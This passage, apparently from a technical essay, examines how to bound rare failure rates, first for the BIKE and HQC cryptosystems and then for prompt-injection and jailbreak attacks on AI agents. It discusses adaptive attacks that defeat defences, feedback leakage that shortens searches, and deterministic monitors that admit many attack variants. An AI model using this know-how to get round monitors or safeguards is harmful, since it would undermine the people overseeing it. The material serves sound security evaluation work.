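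The security proof for reusable keys therefore includes the decoding failure rate. An attacker who makes q queries gains at most q times this rate, plus terms that don't depend on the decoder. For 128-bit security, the average rate over all keys and messages must be below 2^-128, which is too low to measure by simulation.

The designers could still vary the block length, which is half the number of bits. Longer blocks make decoding much easier and hardly affect the difficulty of other attacks. Sendrier and Vasseur (2020), in *About Low DFR for QC-MDPC Decoding*, simulated a new decoder at block lengths short enough for failures to appear, and extended the line through the results. The simulations took several years of single-core computing time in total.

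| Block length | Decodings | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 3.45 billion | 1,253 | 2^-21.4 |
| 9,350 | 23 billion | 102 | 2^-27.7 |
| 11,779 | none | none | 2^-130.7, extrapolated |

The two measured lengths are 150 apart, and the forecast lies 2,429 beyond the second.

Sendrier and Vasseur explicitly assumed that the logarithm of the failure rate, plotted against block length, never bends upwards before it reaches the target. If so, the extrapolated line gives an upper limit on the true rate. All their simulations were consistent with this assumption, as was a mathematical model of a simpler decoder. In *The decoding failure probability of MDPC codes*, Tillich (2018) had also shown, under an assumption he considered very reasonable, that failures become almost exponentially rarer as codes get longer. But his proof lets other parameters grow with the length, while BIKE's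 designers keep them fixed.

Sendrier and Vasseur also knew how the assumption could fail. In related codes, the failure rate first drops steeply (the waterfall) and then levels off (the error floor). The usual cause of the floor is a near-codeword, a cluster of errors that violates too few parity checks for the decoder to detect it easily. They expected near-codewords to have no effect on BIKE unless the code had some algebraic structure that was not immediately apparent.

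### How the curve flattened

A year later, Vasseur (2022) found such a structure. The parity checks in BIKE are shifted copies of one another, and *QC-MDPC codes DFR and the IND-CCA security of BIKE* shows that this alone guarantees that near-codewords exist. Vasseur examined their effect and concluded that the floor lay below the target and that the extrapolation was therefore still valid.

Vasseur also gave a formula for the effect of weak keys. If a share w of all keys fails at a rate d, these keys contribute w × d to the average failure rate. When w is tiny and d is large, a simulation with random keys will almost certainly not draw a weak key, but the contribution can still exceed 2^-128. Vasseur constructed three classes of weak keys and found none that significantly affected the average. For BIKE's block length of 12,323, he extrapolated a failure rate of 2^-146, with a confidence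 interval from 2^-164 to 2^-130. The second of the two measurements behind this estimate contained only five failures.

In *Exploring Decryption Failures of BIKE*, Wang, Wang and Wang then found a class of keys that did matter, in which nearly all the 1s in one half of the key lie close together, either directly or after a certain rearrangement of the positions. Such keys are extremely rare, but they fail often enough to raise the average failure rate to at least 2^-116.61. This is about 2,700 times the target and nearly a billion times Vasseur's central estimate. It is also far outside his interval, which accounted for sampling error in the simulations but assumed that the straight-line extrapolation was correct.

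The attack that Wang and colleagues derived from this is impractical. An attacker would have to try about 2^87 keys to find a weak one and make about 2^29 queries to each. Even a less demanding variant, in which the attacker sends the same messages to every target, needs about 2^99 operations. But the result undermined BIKE's security proof by showing that BIKE fails more often than the proof allows. BIKE's designers responded with a more cautious decoder, which greatly reduced the effect of weak keys, but they could check this only for weak keys that fail often enough to measure.

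To study the error floor, Arpin, Billingsley and colleagues built a scaled-down version of BIKE with only 20 bits of security in *A Study of Error Floor Behavior in QC-MDPC Codes* (2022). Its failure rate is high enough to measure directly in both the waterfall and the floor. They found that the decoder mostly gets stuck in the floor near the near-codewords that Vasseur had described.

Arpin, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Error floor prediction with Markov models for QC-MDPC codes*, used this to forecast failure rates. Their model tracks how many of the remaining errors overlap with a near-codeword at each decoding step. An earlier model without this information failed to predict the error floor. The new one closely matched simulations of small codes, and for BIKE with a block length of 13,477 it gives a failure rate below 2^-129.5, so lengthening the block by about 9% would probably be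 enough. However, the model describes a simpler decoder than the one in BIKE, and the two may fail on different error patterns.

### How far this decided the choice of a standard

In March 2025, NIST chose HQC over BIKE, a similar scheme. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) calls HQC's stable failure-rate analysis "the decisive factor" in its favour. BIKE has smaller keys and messages, while HQC is faster at generating keys and decrypting. NIST couldn't say which combination was better and thought either would be acceptable for most uses.

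The failure rate decided only this comparison. Of the other two candidates, researchers had broken SIKE, and NIST set Classic McEliece aside because interest was limited and a parallel standard was in preparation elsewhere. Alagic and colleagues accepted that small changes would probably bring BIKE's failure rate below the target, but they objected that earlier estimates had been wrong, that new attacks had appeared as late as the final round, and that BIKE would probably need changes after its selection.

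HQC's failure rate is also too low to measure, but its designers can calculate an upper bound. The decoder always succeeds if the number of errors stays below a known threshold, so the designers only need the probability of exceeding that threshold. The calculation assumes that errors in different positions are independent, a simplification they support with theory and experiments. Their estimates remained stable throughout the selection process.

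ML-KEM, which NIST had already standardised as FIPS 203, is similar in this respect. Decryption fails if the sum of many small random terms gets too large. The designers chose the distributions of these terms, so they can calculate the probability of a large sum without extrapolating from observed failures. Wang and colleagues cite work by D'Anvers and others showing that such calculations can underestimate the failure rate of some schemes because individual errors are correlated. But an engineer can check an independence assumption at error rates that are easy to measure, whereas BIKE's designers had to make an assumption about a part of the curve that nobody could observe.

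### What would reveal a floor in a language model

Language models could have error floors for the same reasons. An attack may succeed in several ways, and training may suppress some much more than others. In an invented example, a developer mixes an assistant with a less safe version, as in Logit Path Extrapolation. Most hijackings become ten times rarer with each step of 0.1 towards the finished assistant. One unusual kind succeeds in one run in 10,000 regardless of the mixture, perhaps because the safety training never covered it.

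| α | Common kind | Unusual kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.01% | 40.01% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 0.01% | 4.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.41% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 0.004% | 0.01% | 0.014% |
| 1.0 | 0.0004% | 0.01% | 0.0104% |

A line through the first two or three rows appears to fit perfectly, but it gives 0.0004% for the finished assistant, which is 26 times too low. The most direct evidence of the floor would be a measurement further along the curve. At α = 0.9, the line predicts four successes in 100,000 runs, but the developer would see about 14. The same number of runs on the finished assistant would find about ten successes. Detecting a floor by sampling therefore takes roughly as many runs as measuring a failure rate at the level of the floor.

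The developer can get an earlier warning by sorting the successes by technique instead of only counting them. If one technique makes up a growing share of successes as the total falls, its curve is flatter than the others' and it will eventually account for most successes. Detecting this takes far more successes than estimating a single rate. In the first two rows, the unusual kind accounts for at most one success in 400, so a sample of 50 would probably contain none.

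Smaller or less thoroughly trained models can serve the same purpose as the miniature BIKE. If their failure rates are high enough to measure over the whole range, a developer can fit a line to the frequent failures and check whether it predicts the rare ones. If several of these models have a floor, that is a good reason to expect one in the full-sized model. Finding a straight line in all of them would be weaker evidence that the full-sized model has no floor, because a larger model may have ways of failing that the smaller ones lack.

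A rare but effective type of attack can make forecasts across queries far too low. In the earlier example, the line forecast a worst-query risk of 10^-4.1 among a million queries. If one query in a million uses a technique that works 30% of the time, a set of a million queries has a 63% chance of containing it. If it does, the worst-query risk is almost 4,000 times the forecast. A test of 1,000 queries would almost never include the technique, so the ten highest scores would give no sign of it.

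A developer can look for such techniques and apply Vasseur's formula, multiplying each technique's estimated share of attacks by its success rate. A single success with a new technique can show that the line is wrong. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, as Vasseur's three harmless classes of weak keys illustrate. He and his successors also had a short mathematical description of the code, which they could use to work out where near-codewords must exist and how many there are. Nobody has a comparable description of the texts that can hijack a language model.

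## Attackers who search instead of sampling

Importance sampling and extrapolation estimate how often an attack succeeds when a tester fixes it in advance or draws it from a distribution. An attacker who searches for a text that works has a different probability of success, r(B, s). Even a perfect measurement of the average q(D) may reveal almost nothing about r(B, s).

Suppose an assistant always obeys exactly one of 10^12 possible inputs and never obeys the rest. If D gives all inputs the same weight, q(D) is 10^-12. A red team that tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see no success and report an attack success rate of 0%. An attacker who has found the one input succeeds with probability 1, even if the red team knows q(D) exactly.

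The average does limit some attacks. For a single scenario, let D(a) be the probability that a draw from D is attack a. Then D(a) × p(a, s) is one of the terms that add up to q(D), so

p(a, s) ≤ q(D)/D(a).

If q(D) is below one in a million, a text that makes up a thousandth of D succeeds at most one time in a thousand. For any text whose probability under D is less than q(D), the limit on its success rate is above 1 and therefore uninformative. A searching attacker is likely to end up with one of these rare texts, because developers have usually trained against the common ones.

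### How feedback shortens a search

An attacker who guesses at random needs about 10^12 attempts to find one input in 10^12, which would cost $10 billion at one cent each. A search can need far fewer attempts if the failed ones show how close they came. Böhme (2023) gives an example from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. A small program reads four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. The program checks the characters one at a time, and a fuzzing tool can record how far into the code each input got. If the tool keeps every input that got further than before, and makes new inputs by changing one character of a kept one, it needs only about 10,000 tries. A tool that can also analyse the code needs about three tries.

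With five characters there are about 1.1 × 10^12 possible inputs, roughly as many as in the example above. By the same calculation, a search with feedback takes about 19,000 tries, or $190 at one cent each. It takes far fewer tries than guessing because it adds up the tries for each step instead of multiplying the possibilities for each character.

This works only if partial progress is visible. If the program compared a scrambled version of the whole word, four correct characters would look no different from none, and the attacker would have to guess the whole word at once. Cryptographers design their schemes to reveal as little partial progress as possible. A language model reveals more, because its reply may show whether it noticed an instruction and why it refused. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) found that attacks on seven language models took about a thousand queries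 when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning.

### What a success and a failure establish

Let v be the probability that one particular strategy, within budget B, breaks scenario s. Any lower bound on v is also a lower bound on r(B, s), but an upper bound on v gives no upper bound on r(B, s).

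Suppose a team searches for a text that works, finds one, and succeeds with it in 20 out of 20 repetitions. The 95% lower confidence limit on that text's success probability is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. This is also a lower limit on r for any attacker who has the text, which could be anyone once someone publishes it. Now suppose the team instead runs its whole search 20 times from the start and every run fails. The 95% upper confidence limit on v is 14%, but only for that search procedure and budget. The failures do not lower the upper limit on r below 100%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

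A team can improve the lower limit by trying several strategies and reporting them together. For jailbreaks, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the mean success rate over all variants of an attack, the best variant's rate, and the share of requests that at least one variant broke. If ten variants each break 10% of the requests, the mean and the best rate are both 10%, but the combined share could range from 10%, if they all break the same requests, to 100%, if no two break the same request.

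### The same system against different attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of these defences, typically using fixed collections of attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, tuned it, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences.

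One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a success rate of 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search reached 96%.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack to suit each defence, so the 90% figure does not describe a typical attacker. They also warn against comparing the defences with each other, because the benchmarks varied. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded every time and the fixed attack never did. The humans came from a competition with over 500 participants, and a success by any one of them counted as a success for the group. The automated search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, but the comparison does not show that an average participant would beat it.

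Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a large gap between fixed templates and adaptive methods for newer models too, although only for jailbreaks. Franco tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, while the strongest adaptive method succeeded in 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.5% on Opus 4.8. These percentages have different denominators because Franco counted each of the six templates tried on every request as a separate attempt, but a whole adaptive search as one attempt.

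| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, per attempt | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) |
| Fixed templates, per request | at most 17 of 7,826 (0.22%) | at most 80 of 7,826 (1.02%) |
| Adaptive search, per request | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) |

Based on the published percentages, the adaptive search succeeded about 140 times as often as the templates against Fable 5 and 50 times as often against Opus 4.8. Per request, the ratios are at least 23 and 8. The search also had more tries, with up to 36 rewritten versions allowed per request. If every search had used all 36, its success rate per version would have been 0.14% for Fable 5 and 0.24% for Opus 4.8, so the number of tries might explain much of the gap for Opus 4.8. An attacker who wants one particular request answered will care about the rate per request.

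The comparison between models also depends on the attacker. Franco later tested Fable 5.1, and adaptive search succeeded about as often against it (8.8%) as against Opus 4.8 (8.5%). A simpler method, rewording each request once without feedback, succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 3.0% against Opus 4.8. The later round also used a newer model to write the attacks, because the first was no longer the strongest available, so Franco describes the comparison with Fable 5.1 as one between target-attacker pairs.

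### Estimating the chance of an unseen technique

When a red team has found some successful attacks, it can estimate how likely the next success is to use a technique it has not seen. The estimate is the number of techniques seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of successes observed, n. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

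Suppose a red team sorts 100 successful attacks by technique. Five techniques account for 50, 25, 12, 5 and 3 of them, and five more account for one each. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next success has about a 5% chance of using a new technique. To see why, suppose we remove one of the 100 successes. Its technique is missing from the other 99 only if that technique occurred once, which is true of five of the 100.

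The argument can be made exact. If technique i accounts for a share t_i of all successes, it appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability n × t_i × (1 − t_i)^(n − 1). Adding these probabilities over all techniques and dividing by n gives

E[f₁]/n = Σ t_i × (1 − t_i)^(n − 1).

The right side is the expected probability that, after n − 1 draws, the next draw is of a new kind. The formula needs no assumption about how many techniques exist or how common they are. In a simulation of the code-breaking problem, The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* draws 2,000 keys, of which 802 occur once. The estimate is 802/2,000, or 40.1%, and 41.2% of the next 1,000 keys are new.

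If the red team's 100 successes came from 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds with an unseen technique is about 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A developer who blocks all ten known techniques could then expect the success rate to fall from 1% to about 0.05%, provided that the fix changes nothing else and the attackers behave as before. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five techniques that were each seen once. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1% to 9% for the share of successes that use new techniques.

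*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound on the probability of unseen kinds of failure. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, so a developer can keep testing until it falls below a chosen limit. The basic method assumes that the tester draws tasks independently from those the system will handle in use. An extension can correct for known differences between the test and real use, but a developer rarely knows how future attackers will differ from the red team.

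The estimate also depends on how the team defines a technique. If the team treats its five rare techniques as variants of one, that technique has five successes, no singletons remain, and the estimate falls to zero. If it treats every wording as a separate technique, all 100 are singletons and the estimate is 100%. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this objection for software, where it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. It adds that such estimates require independent observations, which fuzzing does not provide.

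A low count of singletons may also reflect a repetitive attacker. In the three training runs of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's success rate rose while the variety of its texts, measured by the distance between their embeddings, fell by 37% to 39%. The decline was smaller among texts of similar length. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. If such an attacker has 1,000 successes with two techniques, each used more than once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next success uses a new technique is zero. That may be accurate for this attacker, but another attacker could start with a third technique.

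### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have spent years on a similar problem. When a fuzzer has run for a week without a crash, the tester wants to know the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and the path it takes through the program as the animal's species. An input that causes the first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a crash cannot exceed the chance of a new species. The tester can estimate the chance of a new species even when no crash has occurred.

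In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a widely used image library. It tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about 7 × 10^-6. Twelve hours later it was about 8 × 10^-7. If all inputs had been independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule of three would have given a much smaller upper bound on the chance of a crash after the first 12 hours, about 5 × 10^-8. Unlike this bound, the count of rare paths shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program.

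A fuzzer that learns from its results changes the distribution it samples from. In the example with "bad!", a random input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of crashing the program. Once the fuzzer has kept an input with the first three characters right, the next try has about a one in 4,000 chance. The program hasn't changed, but the chance of finding its bug is about a million times higher. An estimate based on all earlier inputs mostly reflects the fuzzer's chances before this improvement.

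In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer learns, a problem they call adaptive bias. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop testing orders of magnitude too early. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, note that the error can go in either direction. To predict how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code, they divide its record into stretches short enough that its behaviour changes little within each, then follow the trend across them. This reduced the error at least tenfold for four of five programs.

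Even with a fixed distribution, the estimate can be badly wrong if one input counts as several discoveries. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), 190 runs of a program leave 1,533 pieces of code that were each reached by exactly one run. Dividing 1,533 by 190 gives about 8, which is impossible for a probability. Only three of the runs reached such pieces, so Lee and Böhme use 3/190, or 1.6%. A red team should likewise count an attack that combines several new techniques as one discovery.

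These corrections are useful for automated red teams, which also build on what has worked. But the corrections estimate only what the same tool would find if it kept running. Böhme notes that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A bug that requires another kind of input doesn't affect the count of rare paths, and neither does an injection that the red team's software would never write.

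### Attackers as the unit of trial

A tester can avoid adaptive bias by counting attackers instead of attempts. The tester recruits m independent attackers, gives each the same budget of time, queries and computing power, and records whether each one breaks the system. An attacker may learn from every failed attempt, because the tester records only one outcome per attacker. If all m attackers fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/m on the chance that another attacker from the same population would succeed with the same budget.

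Counting participants instead of attempts makes the sample much smaller. The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* had 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. If every attempt had failed, the upper bound on the success probability would have been 0.001% counting attempts and 0.65% counting participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, or some 900 per person. If participants shared ideas, the effective sample size would be smaller still.

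Showing with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is at most 1% requires 299 attackers who all fail. If each works for 40 hours at $100 an hour, the test costs about $1.2 million. A 1% bound is still a weak guarantee, since the system may face many attackers and one who succeeds can publish the text. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any of 1,000 future attackers succeeding is at most 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 attackers who all fail.

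Equal budgets are also hard to arrange when people work from home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a defence against jailbreaks, had to estimate red-teamers' hours from periods of activity, calibrated with a survey in which participants may have overstated their time. A bound for one budget also does not apply to a larger one. Böhme found that, with copies of the same fuzzer, finding vulnerabilities at a steadily higher rate takes exponentially more machines, which suggests that a moderate increase in budget adds little if the attacker only runs more copies. An attacker with more time may instead think of a new method.

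The more serious objection is that future attackers do not come from the population that the tester sampled. Suppose 300 attackers all fail, but only three of them are experts. The 95% upper bound on the success probability is 1% for the whole group but 63% for experts, because three experts who each had a 63% chance of success would all fail 5% of the time. If only experts attack the real system, the 63% bound is the relevant one. Real attackers may also stand to gain far more than a competition prize, and they choose when to attack, perhaps after someone has published a new technique.

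A tester can partly answer this objection by making the test attackers stronger than the expected real ones. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers how the defence works, and a tester could also give them more time and feedback than an outsider would get. If no real attacker has a better chance of success than the average test attacker, the bound of 3/m applies to each real attacker. No number of failed attacks can confirm that assumption, and it can go out of date quickly. Franco's two rounds of testing were only months apart, and a stronger attacker model was available by the second round.

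## What a prompt-injection evaluation can claim

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic safety check called auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision, including one in which no prompt injection succeeded. Less than three weeks later, a security researcher published an attack that worked against the same system in most of his runs, which does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's result.

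Auto mode replaces the prompts asking users to approve individual commands. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each tool call and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan web pages, files and tool results for injected instructions.

### 720 attempts without a success

Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack succeeded if it would have caused an irreversible harmful action in real use, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

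This wording leaves open whether each model faced 720 attempts or all three shared them, but the other percentages in the post suggest 720 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, failed in 19.03% of attempts with full access to the computer and in 5.83% with Auto-review, a check similar to auto mode. These rates match 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 240 attempts gives 19.03%. Without auto mode, the Claude models averaged a 0.09% attack success rate, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts. If the three models had shared 720 attempts, a single success would have produced a rate of 0.14%.

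For one model, n is 720 and x is 0. The upper bound depends on how strongly the results of ten runs of the same scenario are correlated. In Anthropic's earlier browser test of Opus 5, the correlation r between attempts in the same environment was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the table uses those values.

| Assumption | Effective n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 720 | 0.42% per attempt |
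| r = 0.4 within a scenario | 157 | 1.9% per attempt |
| r = 0.6 within a scenario | 113 | 2.6% per attempt |
| Only scenarios independent | 72 | 4.1% per scenario, within ten attempts |

The bounds of 0.42% and 4.1% are equivalent if every attempt has the same chance of success, because ten attempts at 0.42% each give a 4.1% chance of at least one success. They are not equivalent if the chance varies between scenarios. Suppose the attack always works in 3% of such scenarios and never works in the rest. A random sample of 72 would include none of the vulnerable scenarios with probability 11%, so the clean result would not be surprising. But the average success rate per attempt would be 3%, seven times the 0.42% bound, while the 4.1% bound on scenarios would still be correct.

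Pooling the three Claude models gives 2,160 clean attempts but still only 72 scenarios.

Even the 4.1% applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. These had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, and none of the tested models had seen them before. The result therefore measures how well finished attacks carry over to newer systems, not what an attacker could achieve by studying auto mode and rewriting the text after each refusal. For Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, switching from finished attacks to adaptive ones raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

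Another test in the same post shows how much the measured rate depends on the choice of attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find cases where auto mode's classifier failed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never received. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. For the same reason, the 0% from the other test cannot be read as the success rate of real attacks.

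### An attack from outside the test

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on 26 August 2026 that was not in the set of 72 scenarios. Crosley reports that its three variants worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs.

Even five runs can rule out a small attack success probability if most of them succeed. Three successes in five runs give a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 15% to 95%, and four in five give 28% to 99.5%. If an attack succeeded only 0.42% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

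The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the attack succeeded in "up to 80%" of attempts. This is the highest of three imprecise estimates, and the true rate for that variant could well be 40%. Rehberger himself notes that the samples are small and that the results are not a general attack success rate. But the difference between 40% and 80% hardly matters to an attacker who can copy the method.

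The 720 failures and Rehberger's successes are compatible because they describe different probabilities. Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate over a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger estimated the success rate of one attack he had searched for. The set almost certainly contained nothing as effective as his attack, since an attack that works 60% of the time has only about a one in 10,000 chance of failing ten times in a row. But a sample of 72 scenarios can easily miss such an attack, and a sample of 7,200 would have missed it too if nobody writing the scenarios had thought of Rehberger's method.

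Whether his attack counts as prompt injection is also debatable. Willison (2026) at first treated it as one but later agreed with a commenter that it doesn't fit the classic definition, because the model never follows malicious instructions from the web page. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. A test that counts only obeyed instructions could correctly record a 0% success rate even if it included this attack. That definition is reasonable for studying one weakness of language models, but someone who wants to know whether a web page can harm their computer needs a test that counts the harm however it happens.

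### Two percentages without a denominator

A percentage, even one with two decimal places, gives less information than a count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the safety of two models it released on 7 October. 鲍 reports in a Chinese news article on the document, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness in a test of its instruction hierarchy and 97.13% for indirect prompt injection.

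The instruction hierarchy is the order of priority among a model's sources of instructions, and a user can attack it directly. For an assistant that reads email, the relevant figure is the 97.13% resistance rate for injections in outside content, which means that about one attempt in 35 succeeded.

The percentages still limit what the counts could have been. If 99.99% is a share of attempts rounded to two decimals, the attack success rate was between 0.005% and 0.015%, so at least one attack succeeded. If exactly one did, there were between 6,667 and 20,000 attempts.

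| Possible counts behind 99.99% | Attack success rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 7,000 | 0.014% | 0.068% |
| 1 success in 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.047% |
| 10 successes in 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.017% |

The smallest test that could produce a reported 97.13% has five successful attacks in 174 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the attack success rate. With 287 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts, the bound would be about 3.2%. Both bounds assume independent attempts and would be higher if the test repeated scenarios or used similar attacks. If OpenAI averaged the results over several categories of attack, the percentage doesn't come from a single pair of counts, and a reader would need the counts for each category.

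OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, its automated red-teamer. In OpenAI's earlier comparison on an older model, GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. A test against GPT-Red is therefore more demanding than a test with stock templates. But OpenAI also trains its models, including GPT-6 Sol, on GPT-Red's attacks. A person who attacks differently might therefore do better than GPT-Red against GPT-6 Sol, even if the same person would have done worse against GPT-5.1.

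### The dispute over probabilistic defences

Almost no one in this debate disputes that training and classifiers make prompt injection less likely to succeed. The disagreement is about whether a lower probability is enough to justify letting an agent handle private data and take irreversible actions.

Developers compare their safeguards with what people would otherwise do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may be less careful in a test environment than with their own files, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

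A modest reduction can also prevent many successful attacks. In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. If someone sent the same attacks to a million such agents, the expected number of successes would fall by 132,000, to about 58,000.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of its staff have made stronger claims in public. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", but the published tests don't establish that.

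Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people for constant approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He also wants more independent confirmation of the 720-attempt result. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeds. Earlier, he discussed a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. Willison took this as a sign that training works, but still advised against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage. This reading is sensible because, although treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.05%, they all targeted one secret in one assistant.

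The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one text, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the same way.

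His advice is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to distrust any product marketed as able to "stop" them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may not be a good fit. He also recommends recording failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. Auto mode similarly tracks blocked actions, and returns to manual approval after three in a row or 20 in a session. This limits an attacker's attempts but leaves the decision to a user, and the testers in Anthropic's study usually approved the dangerous command. A real user who has just seen three warnings might be more careful.

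The Trajectory Labs test provides good evidence about attackers who send the same texts to everyone, but very little about an attacker who searches for a text that works and uses it to steal something irrecoverable. Both sides could therefore accept every number in the test and still disagree about whether to deploy the agent.

### Limits outside the model

Other researchers try to make the outcome depend less on what the model does. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that restricts a system's actions whatever the model outputs. One simple rule is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

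Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested how well such limits work. They built several monitors, programs that check each action a model proposes before it is carried out, and tested them on 33 attack variants that cause harm unless stopped.

| Monitor | Harmful variants admitted |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks of each tool's arguments | 18 of 33 |
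| Stricter checks of the arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 of 33 |

All four monitors are deterministic, but three of them let through between a fifth and four fifths of the attacks. A monitor written in ordinary code still has to enforce the right rule, and mistakes in handling file paths or recipient lists leave gaps that an attacker can find.

Testing a deterministic monitor also requires many different variants of an attack, or a proof that covers all of them. The monitor gives the same verdict for the same action in the same state, so repeating an attack adds no information after the first run. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the simple and the stricter argument checks performed equally well against an attacker with one fixed attempt. Against an attacker who could vary the arguments over up to 25 attempts, the simple check failed in 85% of campaigns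 and the stricter one in 31%.

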